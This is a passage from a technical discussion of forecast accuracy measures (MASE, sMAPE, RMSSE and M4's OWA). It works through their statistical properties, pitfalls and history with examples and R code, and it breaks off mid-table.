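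A random walk shows how much this matters. Its best possible forecast is the naive one, and the average absolute error h steps ahead is √h times the error one step ahead. Averaging √h over the M3 horizons gives the MASE to expect from a perfect forecaster of such a series, if the training part is long enough to estimate the scale well:

| Frequency | Horizons | Expected MASE, one-step scale | Expected MASE, seasonal scale |
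|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 to 6 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Quarterly | 1 to 8 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| Monthly | 1 to 18 | 2.94 | 0.85 |

On a random walk, no method can beat these numbers on average, and most of them are above 1. The seasonal scale also makes monthly scores look better than yearly ones here, although the forecasts are equally good. This may explain part of any gap between yearly and monthly MASEs in a table of M3 results.

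On real data, the increase can be steeper. Tcomp's documentation gives the average MASE at each horizon for the 518 yearly tourism series:

| Method | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.58 | 2.51 | 3.54 | 4.40 |
| Theta | 1.56 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 3.87 |

Theta is more accurate than the naive forecast at every horizon, but all its MASE scores are well above 1. If MASE measured both methods' errors over the same years, the naive forecast would always score 1.

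The naive forecast scores 1.58 even one year ahead, which is the same task as in the scale, so the horizon can't explain that score. A likely reason is that tourism has grown, so changes in the test years are larger than most past changes. Series Y5, for example, grew from 27,186 in 1973 to 116,966 in 2003. The average size of its yearly changes was about 4,500 over the first ten years and 26,000 over the last ten. The average over all the years, which is the scale, is about 15,800. The naive forecast is off by 52,695 for 2004, a MASE of 3.3, and by 117,797 for 2007, a MASE of 7.5.

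With a seasonal scale, the horizon matters less for the first twelve months. The seasonal naive forecast for each of these months is the value from twelve months earlier, and the scale is the average absolute difference over the same interval. The forecast's MASE for these months should therefore be close to 1 if the series keeps varying as it did. On the monthly tourism series, it averages 1.45, so year-on-year changes in the test part were larger than the scale on average. After twelve months, the forecast reuses the last observed year, and the interval becomes 24 months. In M3, this applies to the last six of the eighteen monthly forecasts.

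Finding out whether a method beats a naive forecast on the test part requires scoring the naive forecast there too. In the sales series, the seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 0.95 and the plain naive forecast has a MASE of 3.14. Their ratio is 0.30, the same as the ratio of their mean absolute errors, 5.25 and 17.25. The scale cancels out, so the ratio does not depend on the m used in the scale.

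### Properties of the measure

MASE has no units, because a change of units multiplies the errors and the scale by the same factor.

Adding the same number to every value doesn't change the MASE either, because the errors and the differences stay the same. A MASE for temperatures is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Percentage errors lack this property. Adding 100 to all the sales and forecasts lowers the sMAPE of the seasonal naive forecast from 8.2 to 3.1. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026), which scores a simple neural network on M4 data with both measures, reports that the M4 organisers added a constant to series with very low or negative values so that their minimum was 10. The constant affects every sMAPE on those series but no MASE.

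MASE also gives the same penalty to forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount. Forecasts for the sales series that are too high by 4, 4, 7 and 6 have a MASE of 0.95, and so do forecasts that are too low by those amounts, whereas sMAPE is lower for the high forecasts. An error of 6 also counts the same in a weak quarter as in a strong one, which a firm that pays for each unsold item would probably prefer, though a forecaster who thinks in percentages might not.

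MASE can be used on series with zeros and negative values because the formula never divides by an actual value or by a single error. The score is undefined if all the training differences in the scale are zero. With m = 1, this happens only when the training part is completely flat, which is rare. The seasonal scale is also zero when a series repeats exactly every year. For example, a quarterly series that repeats 10, 20, 30, 20 has a seasonal scale of zero, although its one-step scale is 10. The seasonal scale can't be calculated from a training part of m values or fewer, but M3's minimum lengths rule this out.

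### Tests of equal accuracy

One method will nearly always have a lower score than another, if only by chance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argues that MASE has a further advantage when a researcher wants to test whether a difference is real. The standard test is one that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each period, the researcher subtracts one method's loss, such as its absolute error, from the other's. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its estimated standard deviation:

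$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}_{\bar{d}}}.$$

If the methods are equally accurate and there are many forecasts, DM should approximately follow a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±1.96 would occur only 5% of the time. Diebold and Mariano wrote that this held for any loss, but Franses objects that the losses must have a finite mean and variance. Squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors normally do. Percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast may not, because their denominators can be arbitrarily close to zero.

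Franses tested this by simulation. Each run generated 2,000 values of

$$y_t = 5x_{1,t} + 5x_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where ε is random noise with a variance of 0.25. One model used only x₁ to forecast y and the other only x₂, which made them equally accurate by construction. The first 1,000 values served to estimate the models, and the models then forecast the remaining 1,000 one step at a time, with new estimates after each step. Franses repeated this 10,000 times and calculated DM with six losses. In one version of the experiment both x's had a mean of 0, and in the other their means were 10 and −10.

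With squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, the 10,000 values of DM followed the normal distribution in both versions. With percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast, their distribution was far from normal and differed between the two versions. A researcher who used the usual threshold of 1.96 with any of these last three losses would not know the test's false positive rate.

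The result supports MASE and the plain mean absolute error equally. Dividing every error in a series by the same scale divides both the numerator and the denominator of DM by that scale, so the two measures give the same DM. Hyndman's forecast package has included the DM test since 2008, and its function takes the unscaled errors of the two methods.

Percentage errors also behave worse in the experiment than they would on M3 data. In both versions of the experiment, y has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 7, so it often crosses zero. For a series that stays between 4,000 and 6,000, percentage errors would have finite variance and should not cause this problem. The result for sMAPE also depends on the formula. Franses uses Makridakis's 1993 version, which has no upper limit. The version with the sum of absolute values is bounded, so its mean and variance are always finite.

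Franses had 1,000 one-step forecasts of a single series, while M3 has at most 18 forecasts per series, all made from the same starting point. A test on M3 therefore has to compare the methods across series, where the scale no longer cancels out. A few series with very small scales can then produce the extreme values that MASE avoids within a single series.

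## Where MASE gives misleading scores

The MASE of one series is a ratio of two average errors, so the MASE of a method on all of M3 is an average of 3,003 ratios. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, objected that such an average favours the benchmark and that a few series with very small scales can dominate it. They wanted to know whether managers' manual changes to software forecasts had helped. Their data were 6,882 one-month-ahead forecasts for 412 products of a European maker of household and personal care goods, whose managers had changed 69% of the software's forecasts.

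### Averages of ratios

Suppose method A makes half the error of method B on one series and twice the error on another:

| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Error of B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A divided by B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B divided by A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With B as the benchmark, A seems 25% worse. With A as the benchmark, B seems 25% worse. This happens because a ratio can fall at most 1 below 1 but can rise above it without limit. The imbalance is slight for small differences and severe for large ones:

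| Error smaller or larger by a factor of | Reward | Penalty | Average of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 2.13 |

Davydenko and Fildes recommend the geometric mean instead. It multiplies the ratios and takes a root, so a halving and a doubling cancel: √(0.5 × 2) = 1. For several series, with $r_i$ as the method's mean absolute error on series i divided by the benchmark's and $n_i$ as the number of forecasts, their measure is

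$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}.$$

In R:

```r
avg_rel_mae <- function(mae, bench, n = rep(1, length(mae))) {
  exp(sum(n * log(mae / bench)) / sum(n))
}

mean(c(1, 2) / c(2, 1))          # 1.25
avg_rel_mae(c(1, 2), c(2, 1))    # 1
```

Whether halving the error on one series offsets doubling it on another depends on how much each error matters to the user. If the benchmark is off by 10 units on both series and every unit of error matters equally, a method that is off by 5 and 20 is worse, because its total error is 25 instead of 20. The arithmetic mean correctly ranks the benchmark higher in this case. The geometric mean suits a user who cares about the proportional improvement on a typical series. The objection is also weaker when MASE compares two entrants, such as Theta and ForecastPro, since neither of them supplies the denominator.

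On the manufacturer's data, the choice of average made a modest difference:

| Managers' changes | MASE before | MASE after | AvgRelMAE of the changed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward (3,394) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Downward (1,385) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| All (4,779) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The managers' upward changes to the forecasts did not reduce the error as measured by MASE, but they reduced it by 4% as measured by AvgRelMAE. The overall improvement was 6% by MASE and 10% by AvgRelMAE. MAPE was much more misleading than MASE, because it rose from 48% to 57% and made the managers' changes look harmful.

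The geometric mean, however, is zero if a method forecasts even one series perfectly, and one near-perfect result can outweigh many bad ones. A method with twice the benchmark's error on five series and a hundredth of the benchmark's error on a sixth has an AvgRelMAE of 0.83, which makes it look 17% better than the benchmark.

With only one forecast per series, the measure becomes the geometric mean of single relative errors, which favours methods whose forecasts are usually very close but occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes simulated two methods with the same error variance, one with normally distributed errors and the other with more extreme errors. The second method scored 31% better on the geometric mean. Their experiments suggest that this effect is negligible with more than four forecasts per series. M3 has at least six forecasts per series, though they are not independent.

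### Small and unstable scales

Extreme scores do more damage than the choice of average. Here are two methods on ten invented series, one of which hardly moved during its training part and has a scale of 0.1:

| | MASE on each of nine ordinary series | MASE on the tenth | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8 | 30 | 3.72 |
| Method B | 1.0 | 20 | 2.90 |

Method A is 20% more accurate than method B on nine series out of ten, but B has the better mean MASE because of one series with a tiny scale, on which A is off by 3 units and B by 2. The geometric mean of the ratios of A's error to B's is 0.85, which favours A. The scale cancels out of each ratio, so a tiny scale doesn't affect the result.

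Davydenko and Fildes found such extreme scores in short series. Leaving out the largest scores does not fix this, because scaled errors are heavily skewed and trimming them biases the mean. The logarithms of the relative errors are more symmetric. *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) therefore suggests dropping the highest and lowest 5% of the weighted logarithms if these are not normally distributed, and using a signed-rank test to check whether the average logarithm differs from zero.

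Dividing by the mean of the series instead of the naive error makes small denominators rarer. But on the manufacturer's data, the managers scored slightly worse than the software on this measure (0.37 against 0.36), and slightly better after trimming (0.31 against 0.33). A post on R-bloggers says that the mean of a series with a trend changes as new data arrive, which changes the score. MASE handles a steady trend better because the naive errors reflect it.

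Even without extreme values, a scale computed from a short training part depends partly on chance. *Foundation or Formula?*, the simulation study of TimesFM-3, generated 200 series at each length from the same seasonal ARIMA process, so the scales at a given length differed only by chance. The coefficient of variation of the scale (its standard deviation divided by its mean) was 0.33 with 24 monthly values and 0.09 with 200 monthly values.

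A scale a third below its average raises the MASE by half, while a scale a third above lowers it by only a quarter. Random variation in the scale therefore raises the average MASE, by roughly a tenth when the scale's coefficient of variation is 0.33. The scale varies more in short series because it is estimated from fewer observations, and this alone can make them look harder to forecast than long ones.

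The scale of a 24-month series rests on 12 seasonal differences, as many as in M3's shortest quarterly series. If the differences were independent and normally distributed around zero, the coefficient for k of them would be about 0.76/√k:

| Training part | Differences in the scale | Coefficient if independent | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 24 months | 12 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Simulated, 200 months | 188 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
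| M3, shortest quarterly (16 values) | 12 | 0.22 | |
| M3, shortest yearly (14) | 13 | 0.21 | |
| M3, median yearly (19) | 18 | 0.18 | |
| M3, shortest monthly (48) | 36 | 0.13 | |
| M3, median monthly (115) | 103 | 0.07 | |

The simulated figures are about one and a half times the theoretical ones, probably because neighbouring seasonal differences tend to be similar. For the same reason, M3's coefficients could be higher than those in the table, though they could be lower for series that grow steadily. Judging by the table, the scale still seems to be a rough estimate for most yearly series and a fairly good one for most monthly series.

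More data do not always help. For a second simulated process, whose trend and seasonal pattern both change slowly, the coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every series length. The slope of the trend drifts at random, so even long series can differ greatly in their typical changes.

### What the scale measures

The MASE scale measures how well the naive forecast fit a series' past, not how hard the series is to forecast. For random noise around a fixed average, the best forecast is that average, which has an expected MASE of 0.71 with the one-step scale. For a random walk, the best one-step forecast has an expected MASE of 1. For a series that tends to alternate above and below its average, with a correlation of −0.9 between successive values, the best one-step forecast scores about 0.22. Each forecast is the best possible for its series, but a reader who saw only the scores would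 think some were much better than others.

Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, came across a related effect in 47,992 monthly series from M4. Catt estimated from the training part how much each value reveals about the value a given number of months later, and sorted the series into ten groups by the result. The median MASE was:

| Method | Least forecastable tenth | Most forecastable tenth |
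|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| N-BEATS, a neural network | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.84 | 1.24 |

The seasonal naive forecast has worse MASE scores on strongly seasonal series, which should be easier for it. Catt explains that its training errors are small on these series, which makes the scale small and the MASE large. This explanation is incomplete, because its test errors should be small there too. Evidently the test errors don't shrink as much as the scale does, perhaps because some of the series were unusually calm during the training period.

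### Longer horizons and changes after the training part

Because MASE's scale uses errors only one step or one season ahead, even the best possible forecaster can score well above 1 at longer horizons, as the random-walk example in the previous section showed. When Hyndman and Koehler applied MASE to M3 in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, they gave a separate score for each horizon. They explained that a score of 2 meant errors about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the training part. This is accurate, but readers cannot tell from it whether 2 is a good score at that horizon.

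Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the mismatch also means scores can't be compared across datasets with different horizons. One remedy is to calculate the scale from naive errors at the same horizon as the forecast, so that a forecast six years ahead is divided by the average change over six years. They warn that this can be complicated to implement and harder to interpret. It also leaves fewer changes to average. A yearly series with 14 training values has only eight six-year changes, and these overlap.

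A change in the series after the training part is a separate problem. In the invented quarterly series below, the scale is 2, and the model is always somewhat more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast:

| After the training part | Model's error | Seasonal naive error | Model's MASE | Seasonal naive MASE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| The level jumps by 30 | 24 | 30 | 12 | 15 | 0.80 |
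| Year-on-year changes triple | 4.5 | 6 | 2.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Year-on-year changes halve | 0.75 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The model's MASE ranges from 0.38 to 12, although its advantage over the seasonal naive forecast barely changes. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate the jump with a model that has a MASE above 1 even though it is more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on the test part. One such jump also raises the average. If 50 series have a MASE of 0.75 and one has a MASE of 12, the average is 0.97. Clements and Hendry considered such shifts common in economic data.

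A jump within the training part has the opposite effect, and the effect is much larger with the seasonal scale. For example, a monthly series might have 60 training values whose one-step and seasonal differences are all about 2, except that the level jumps by 50 halfway through. The jump affects one of the 59 one-step differences but 12 of the 48 seasonal ones. It raises the one-step scale from 2 to 2.8 and the seasonal scale from 2 to 14. A forecast that is off by 7 on average then has a seasonal MASE of 0.5 instead of 3.5.

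### The reward for forecasting the median

MASE is based on absolute errors, so the forecast with the lowest expected score is the median of the possible outcomes. Raising a forecast by one unit adds one unit of error for every outcome below it and removes one unit for every outcome above the new forecast. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above the forecast, and stops doing so at the median. Dividing the errors by the scale does not change which forecast has the lowest expected score.

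For a product that rarely sells, the median is zero. Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, recommended MASE for exactly this kind of data. Hyndman's example was the lubricant series, and these are three of its scores on the test part:

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Naive | 0.20 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.33 |
| Croston's method | 0.45 |

Croston's method was designed for intermittent sales. It estimates the average size of a sale and the average gap between sales, and uses them to calculate monthly demand. It still did worst of the three methods, while the naive forecast, the simplest, did best. This is probably because the last training month had no sales, so the naive forecast was zero for every test month, and most of those months had no sales either.

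The spare part from the earlier sMAPE example shows the effect more clearly. Suppose its sales over ten training months are 5, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, and the ten test months repeat them:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 2 (the average) | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

MASE favours the forecast of zero, as sMAPE did. RMSSE, a version with squared errors, favours the average.

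M3 has no intermittent series, so the effect is smaller there, but it remains because many business series are skewed, with a mean above the median. Davydenko and Fildes note in their 2016 chapter that fitting a model usually produces forecasts suited to squared errors. A model fitted to logarithms and converted back gives forecasts suited to absolute errors, which gives it an advantage on MASE even if it describes the series no better. TimesFM-3 also uses the median as its single-number forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers that score by absolute error, train their own method to minimise it and train all the competing methods on squared error.

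### RMSSE and the M5 competition

RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, squares the errors in both parts of the MASE formula and takes the root of the result:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\dfrac{1}{n-1}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}.$$

The mean minimises expected squared error, so a method can no longer gain by forecasting zero for a product that sells only occasionally. The M5 competition, whose results Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) reported in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, used this squared-error measure because of the kind of data it had. According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, the 42,840 series were sales at the American retailer Walmart, and most were intermittent.

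The M5 series also included totals for departments, product categories and stores. The average of a total is the sum of the averages of its parts, but medians don't add up this way. If a shop stocks 100 parts like the one above, the median forecast for each part is zero, so the forecasts add up to zero even though the shop sells about 200 units a month. Under MASE, the best forecasts for single products could therefore add up to a different number from the best forecast for their department.

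RMSSE squares errors, so it gives large ones more weight than MASE does. Four errors of 2 have a lower RMSSE than three perfect forecasts and one error of 6, but a higher MASE. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore prefer MASE when a score should not depend heavily on outliers. An outlier in the training part also affects RMSSE more. The jump of 50 that raised the one-step MASE scale from 2 to 2.8 raises the RMSSE scale from 2 to 6.8. RMSSE shares MASE's other weaknesses, since it also averages ratios and takes its scale from the training part. M3 has no intermittent series, so there is less reason to replace MASE with RMSSE there.

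### Which comparisons avoid these faults

A researcher can avoid several of these faults and still use absolute errors. One option is to divide one method's error by another's on each series and summarise the ratios with a geometric mean or a signed-rank test. Another is to report the median MASE over all series instead of the mean. A third is to divide a method's average MASE by a benchmark's average MASE on the same test parts, as in M4's combined score.

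| Fault of the average MASE | Ratio on each series | Median MASE | Average divided by the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ratios count more than small ones | removed | removed | remains |
| Tiny scales dominate | removed | removed | remains |
| One-step scale for longer horizons | removed | remains | mostly removed |
| Change after the training part | mostly removed | removed if few series change | partly removed |
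| Reward for forecasting the median | remains | remains | remains |

Dividing a method's MASE by a benchmark's MASE on each series removes the most faults, because the scale cancels out. In the TimesFM-3 study, these paired ratios were much less affected by the unstable scale than the MASE values were. However, the ratio is undefined when the benchmark forecasts every value in the test part exactly, which can happen in series with long runs of one value.

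A method that forecasts 40% of the series very badly can have the same median MASE as one that is only mediocre on them, because the median doesn't depend on how large the worst scores are.

If a method's average MASE is divided by a benchmark's, a score of 1 means the method matched the benchmark's average over the same horizons and the same changes in the series. The division does not correct for tiny scales, which affect both averages. In the ten-series example, with B as the benchmark, A scores 3.72/2.90 = 1.28 and seems 28% worse, although it is more accurate on nine of the ten series.

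## How reporting sMAPE and MASE together became the convention

The M3 results listed every method's average sMAPE, so anyone with a new method had to report sMAPE to show where it would have ranked. MASE came into use separately, through an article, forecasting software and a competition on tourism data. In 2018 the M4 competition combined the two measures in a single score, and many papers have reported both since.

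### Separate histories, 2000 to 2018

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, write that many papers treat Theta as the benchmark to beat because it did best in M3. Their version of Theta had an sMAPE of 16.72 on the yearly M3 series. Hyndman and Billah reported 16.62 in 2003, and the original entry scored 16.97. These results, from three teams over almost twenty years, are comparable because all three used the same measure.

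NN3, a competition for neural networks, took its series from M3's monthly data and kept sMAPE. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* that none of the competition's 22 neural networks and related methods beat Theta.

Hyndman and Koehler circulated *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* as a working paper in 2005 and published it in 2006. By July 2007 Hyndman's R package `forecast` reported MASE, so users didn't have to program it themselves. The tourism forecasting competition then used MASE to compare methods on 1,311 series. George Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and two co-authors described the competition in a 2008 working paper and a 2011 article.

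The tourism competition did not introduce MASE, although it sometimes gets the credit. The measure was already three years old when the competition's working paper appeared. OTexts' *3.8 Further reading*, a page from the textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, names the 2006 article as the one that introduced it, and they both worked on the tourism competition. The mistake may come from the competition's place in the history of such contests. *The future of forecasting competitions* lists the measures of seventeen competitions, and the tourism competition is the earliest with MASE:

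| Competition | Year in the list | Measure for single-number forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| M3 | 2000 | sMAPE (M3 also used four others) |
| NN3 | 2006 | sMAPE |
| Tourism | 2011 | MASE |
| Web Traffic, on the Kaggle platform | 2017 | sMAPE |
| M4 | 2018 | OWA, which combines sMAPE and MASE |
| M5 | 2020 | weighted RMSSE |

Only M4 used both sMAPE and MASE, and none of the eleven competitions other than M3 and M4 used either. Reporting both is therefore a habit of researchers who work with the M3 and M4 data, not a rule for forecasting competitions in general.

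Makridakis and colleagues applied both measures to M3 data in March 2018, while their M4 competition was running. An earlier study by Ahmed and co-authors had compared eight machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series, using sMAPE alone. Makridakis and colleagues took the same series, added two machine learning methods and eight statistical ones, and calculated MASE as well. They did so because sMAPE penalises low forecasts more than high ones, and because they wanted to know whether a second measure would lead to the same conclusions. It did, since the statistical methods were more accurate on both measures. (More complex methods that learn from many series have since overtaken them, beginning with M4.)

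### M4's overall weighted average

M4 ranked its entries by OWA, the overall weighted average. The University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page says that the results also show sMAPE and MASE separately, but the first prize of €9,000 went to the entry with the best OWA. The formula is

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right),$$

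where a bar means the average over all series. Naive2 itself has an OWA of 1, and lower is better. The division by Naive2's scores puts the two measures on a common scale. Without it, a method with an sMAPE of 12 and a MASE of 1.2 would have a plain average of 6.6, which depends almost entirely on sMAPE.

Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, report that the organisers averaged sMAPE and MASE to get one final ranking because the two measures could rank the methods differently, despite a correlation of about 0.90.

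The order of the steps matters. M4 averaged each measure over all 100,000 series and only then divided by Naive2's average. Here is the calculation for three invented series:

| | Method's sMAPE | Naive2's sMAPE | Method's MASE | Naive2's MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Series 2 | 10 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Series 3 | 22 | 31 | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Average | 12 | 15 | 1.20 | 1.33 |

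The ratios of the averages are 12/15 = 0.80 and 1.20/1.33 = 0.90, so the OWA is 0.85 and the method seems 15% better than Naive2. Dividing within each series before averaging would give 1.18, and the method would seem 18% worse. The difference comes from series 1, where both forecasts are good but the method's errors are twice as large as Naive2's. The organisers considered averaging before dividing more robust than averaging relative errors. Averaging first also gives series with high scores the most influence.

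M3 and M4 also averaged sMAPE differently. According to Makridakis and colleagues' M5 article, the first three competitions weighted every forecast equally, while M4 averaged within each series and then weighted every series equally. Suppose a method has an sMAPE of 17 on M3's yearly data, 9 on the quarterly, 14 on the monthly and 4 on the "other" series. Its overall sMAPE is 13.1 if every forecast counts equally and 12.8 if every series does. That difference is about as large as the one between Theta's published 13.01 and Hyndman's recalculated 12.76, so the averaging method may explain the discrepancy that puzzled him.

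The two halves of OWA don't weigh the data equally either. For the winning entry, by Slawek Smyl, Egrioglu and Fildes give these medians:

| Measure | Yearly series | Monthly series |
|---|---|---|
| sMAPE | 7.85 | 6.81 |
| MASE | 2.14 | 0.69 |

A typical yearly series therefore adds about three times as much to the MASE average as a typical monthly one, but only slightly more to the sMAPE average. A method that is unusually accurate on yearly data gains more from MASE than from sMAPE.

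Entrants also needed to know the seasonal period used to scale MASE. Castle and colleagues, who took part in M4, did not learn which periods it used until the competition had ended. For weekly data, M4 used a period of 1, although a year has 52 weeks.

### Naive2 and its seasonality test

OWA depends on Naive2, so two people who build Naive2 differently will get different OWAs from the same forecasts. If a test finds a seasonal pattern, M4's version removes it before forecasting and puts it back afterward. Otherwise, and for all yearly data, Naive2 is the same as the plain naive forecast.

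The test uses autocorrelations. The autocorrelation at lag k, written $r_k$, measures how closely values k periods apart move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a seasonal quarterly series, values four quarters apart should be similar, so $r_4$ should be high. For a training part of n values and a seasonal period m, M4 calculated

$$R = \frac{n\,r_m^2}{1 + 2\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m-1} r_j^2}$$

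and treated the series as seasonal if R was above 2.71. If the series had no real seasonal pattern, and the test's assumptions held, R would exceed this value 10% of the time. M4's code also treated any series with fewer than three full cycles as non-seasonal. The invented sales series has only two years of training data, so M4's Naive2 would forecast 54 for every quarter, despite the obvious peak each summer. All the quarterly and monthly series in M3 have at least four years.

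To estimate a factor for each season, M4 divided each value by the moving average of one full seasonal cycle centred on that value. It then averaged the ratios for each season and rescaled these averages so that their mean was 1.

Castle and colleagues found that the test detects seasonality too often. It assumes that the autocorrelations at shorter lags are not significant, but most economic series change slowly, so the autocorrelation at lag m is high even without a seasonal pattern. For example, a straight line with 44 values, the median length of M3's quarterly training parts, has first four autocorrelations of 0.93, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.73. R is then 4.25, so the test classifies the line as seasonal. The error is harmless here because every seasonal factor is 1, but on a noisy trend the factors pick up some of the noise. Castle and colleagues got fewer false detections by applying the test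 to changes in the logarithm of the series.

These R functions follow M4's procedure:

```r
seasonal <- function(x, m) {
  n <- length(x)
  if (m == 1 || n < 3 * m) return(FALSE)
  r <- acf(x, lag.max = m, plot = FALSE)$acf[-1]
  n * r[m]^2 / (1 + 2 * sum(r[1:(m - 1)]^2)) > 1.645^2
}

naive2 <- function(x, m, h) {
  x <- as.numeric(x)
  s <- rep(1, length(x))
  if (seasonal(x, m)) {
    d <- decompose(ts(x, frequency = m), type = "multiplicative")
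    s <- as.numeric(d$seasonal)
  }
  tail(x / s, 1) * rep(tail(s, m), length.out = h)
}

seasonal(1:44, 4)                               # TRUE, for a straight line
naive2(c(40, 60, 80, 50, 44, 66, 88, 54), 4, 4) # 54 54 54 54
```

Published code may use other settings. *R/forecast_naive2.R*, a function adapted from M4's code, has a default significance level of 0.05. The threshold of 1.645 (the square root of 2.71) cuts off 5% of a normal distribution in one tail and 10% in both, so users need to check whether the level is one-tailed or two-tailed.

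A less accurate Naive2 lowers every method's OWA, which makes every method look better. It can also change a close ranking if it raises Naive2's sMAPE and MASE by different proportions. A paper that reports OWA should therefore also report Naive2's sMAPE and MASE.

### Reasons to report both measures

The simplest reason for reporting both measures is continuity with earlier work. Researchers can use sMAPE to compare a new result with the table published in 2000 and two decades of papers on M3, and MASE to compare it with the tourism competition and later work that avoids percentage errors.

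Managers also find a percentage easier to understand than a ratio to past naive errors. *The future of forecasting competitions* says that researchers now generally prefer relative and scaled errors, but that percentage errors still dominate in practice because they are more intuitive. However, sMAPE can differ from the percentage a manager would expect. In Hyndman's recalculation of the M3 scores, Theta has an sMAPE of 12.76 but a MAPE of 17.42. Someone who reads 12.76 as "off by about 13% of actual sales" would underestimate the average percentage error. MAPE would be a better choice for managers on M3, where every value is positive.

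The best reason to report both measures is that each can reveal some of the other's faults. sMAPE penalises low forecasts more than equally inaccurate high ones, whereas MASE penalises them equally. A series that barely changed over its training period can dominate the average MASE, but that lack of movement doesn't inflate its sMAPE. When the measures disagree, the next step is to look for the series responsible. In the same recalculation, ForecastPro and ForecastX are almost level on sMAPE, at 13.06 and 13.09, but ForecastX has the better MASE, 1.42 against 1.47. Similarly, in M4, Srihari Jaganathan and P.K.S. Prakash finished second on sMAPE but fourth on OWA with the entry described in *A combination-based forecasting method for the M4-competition*.

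The measures also react differently to growth. Castle and colleagues worked out roughly what the naive forecast should score one step ahead on several kinds of series. If a series grows by a steady percentage, its MASE rises with the length of the training part, while its sMAPE hardly changes. Take a yearly series that grows by exactly 5% a year:

| Training values | Naive forecast's sMAPE, one year ahead | Its MASE |
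|---|---|---|
| 19 (M3's yearly median) | 4.9 | 1.54 |
| 41 (M3's yearly maximum) | 4.9 | 2.33 |

The longer series has a higher MASE because its training period includes more early years, when yearly changes were small. It is no harder to forecast, as its unchanged sMAPE shows.

### Objections to the pair

Agreement between sMAPE and MASE is weak evidence when they share a fault. For the spare part in the earlier examples, which sells in four months out of ten, a forecast of zero scores better than the correct average on both measures. A researcher who compared the two, or combined them in OWA, would be wrongly reassured. Both are also poor at revealing rare, very large errors, which squared errors would show.

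Averaging the two measures can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two methods have these scores relative to Naive2:

| | sMAPE ratio | MASE ratio | OWA | With 60% of the weight on sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.840 |
| Method Y | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.845 | 0.848 |

Y wins on OWA, but X wins if sMAPE gets slightly more weight. Equal weights are a reasonable convention, but the definitions of the measures give no reason to prefer them to a 60/40 split. Reporting the two scores separately gives readers more information than reporting only the combined score.

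Egrioglu and Fildes objected to another step, the use of means in OWA, because the sMAPE and MASE values of single series are heavily skewed. When they used medians instead, Smyl dropped to second place behind Pablo Montero-Manso's team, but the two scores were nearly tied (0.8048 and 0.8037) and the top three entries were the same. Egrioglu and Fildes's count of how often each of the ten leading methods had the lowest sMAPE is more informative. Smyl's method led with 18.5% of the series, but the method ranked tenth by OWA came next with 14.2%, so an overall average is of little use for choosing a method for a particular series.

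A more basic problem is that sMAPE and MASE can reward different forecasts, so a forecaster who has to submit one number for both may have to compromise. Suppose a new product will sell 40, 100 or 250 units, with probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%, and its MASE scale is 50:

| Forecast | Expected sMAPE | Expected MASE |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 73.7 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 77.1 | 1.89 |
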